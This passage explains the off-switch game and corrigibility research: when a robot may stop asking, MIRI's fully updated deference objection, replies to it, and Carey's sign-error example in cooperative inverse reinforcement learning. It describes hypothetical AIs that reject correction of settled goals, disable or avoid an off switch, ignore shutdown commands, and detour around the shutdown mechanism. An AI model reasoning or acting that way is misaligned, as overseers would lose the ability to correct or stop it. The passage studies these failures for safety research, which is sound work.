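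The same calculation suggests when a robot may stop asking. At 99 per cent confidence, consulting Alice gains at most 0.1, so the robot should go ahead without asking if the harm from interrupting her is greater than that. This rule is reasonable if the robot is right 99 per cent of the time when it is 99 per cent confident. But if the true reward function is missing from its candidates, the robot can be completely confident in the wrong one.

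### Fully updated deference

The robot defers only because it expects to learn something. Once its beliefs have settled, it no longer has that reason to defer, whether the beliefs are right or wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as MIRI's reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which favours robots that are uncertain about what people want. The post imagines an AI that sincerely tries to serve human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It would welcome correction about the colour, which it is unsure of, but not about the paperclips, because every reward function it considers possible values them.

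Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve makes no difference either, because the AI can average over what is left and treat the result as a fixed goal. Before its beliefs settle, a capable AI might also avoid being switched off because it expects to learn more by staying on and watching people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

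Defenders of the approach reply that the objection depends on a bad list of candidates. If the list includes the true reward function, and the AI has a good enough model of how people behave, its beliefs should get as close to the truth as the evidence allows. An AI that then ignored a mistaken shutdown command would be doing what the person wanted. This is correct, but people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got the candidates or the model wrong, and deference based on uncertainty is weakest then.

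A second reply is that a robot's beliefs may take a long time to settle, and people could use that time to find errors and improve the candidates. This reply is more persuasive for a robot that learns slowly under supervision than for one that can quickly work out what it will eventually believe.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. The off-switch game is a special case of CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The robot doesn't know which, and learns from the person's instructions. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. If so, the robot values the bad outcome at 54. It then takes the risky action whatever it believes about the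 person, and ignores an instruction to shut down.

The error coincides with the bad outcome 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would do better without the robot. Carey chose the numbers to produce this result, and they don't show how common such errors are. The theorem about the off switch gives no protection here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct.

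Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code rather than on a perfect set of beliefs. If the robot must obey the shutdown instruction, the person can tell it to take the safe action and switch it off if it disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. But a robot with the sign error will avoid the place where the person can give that instruction if it can find a detour. If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it will shut down every time, even when it has no error. A reward equal to what it would have earned by carrying on works if taking the detour slightly reduces its reward, but fails if the robot can gain anything there, for example by reusing the parts of the shutdown button.
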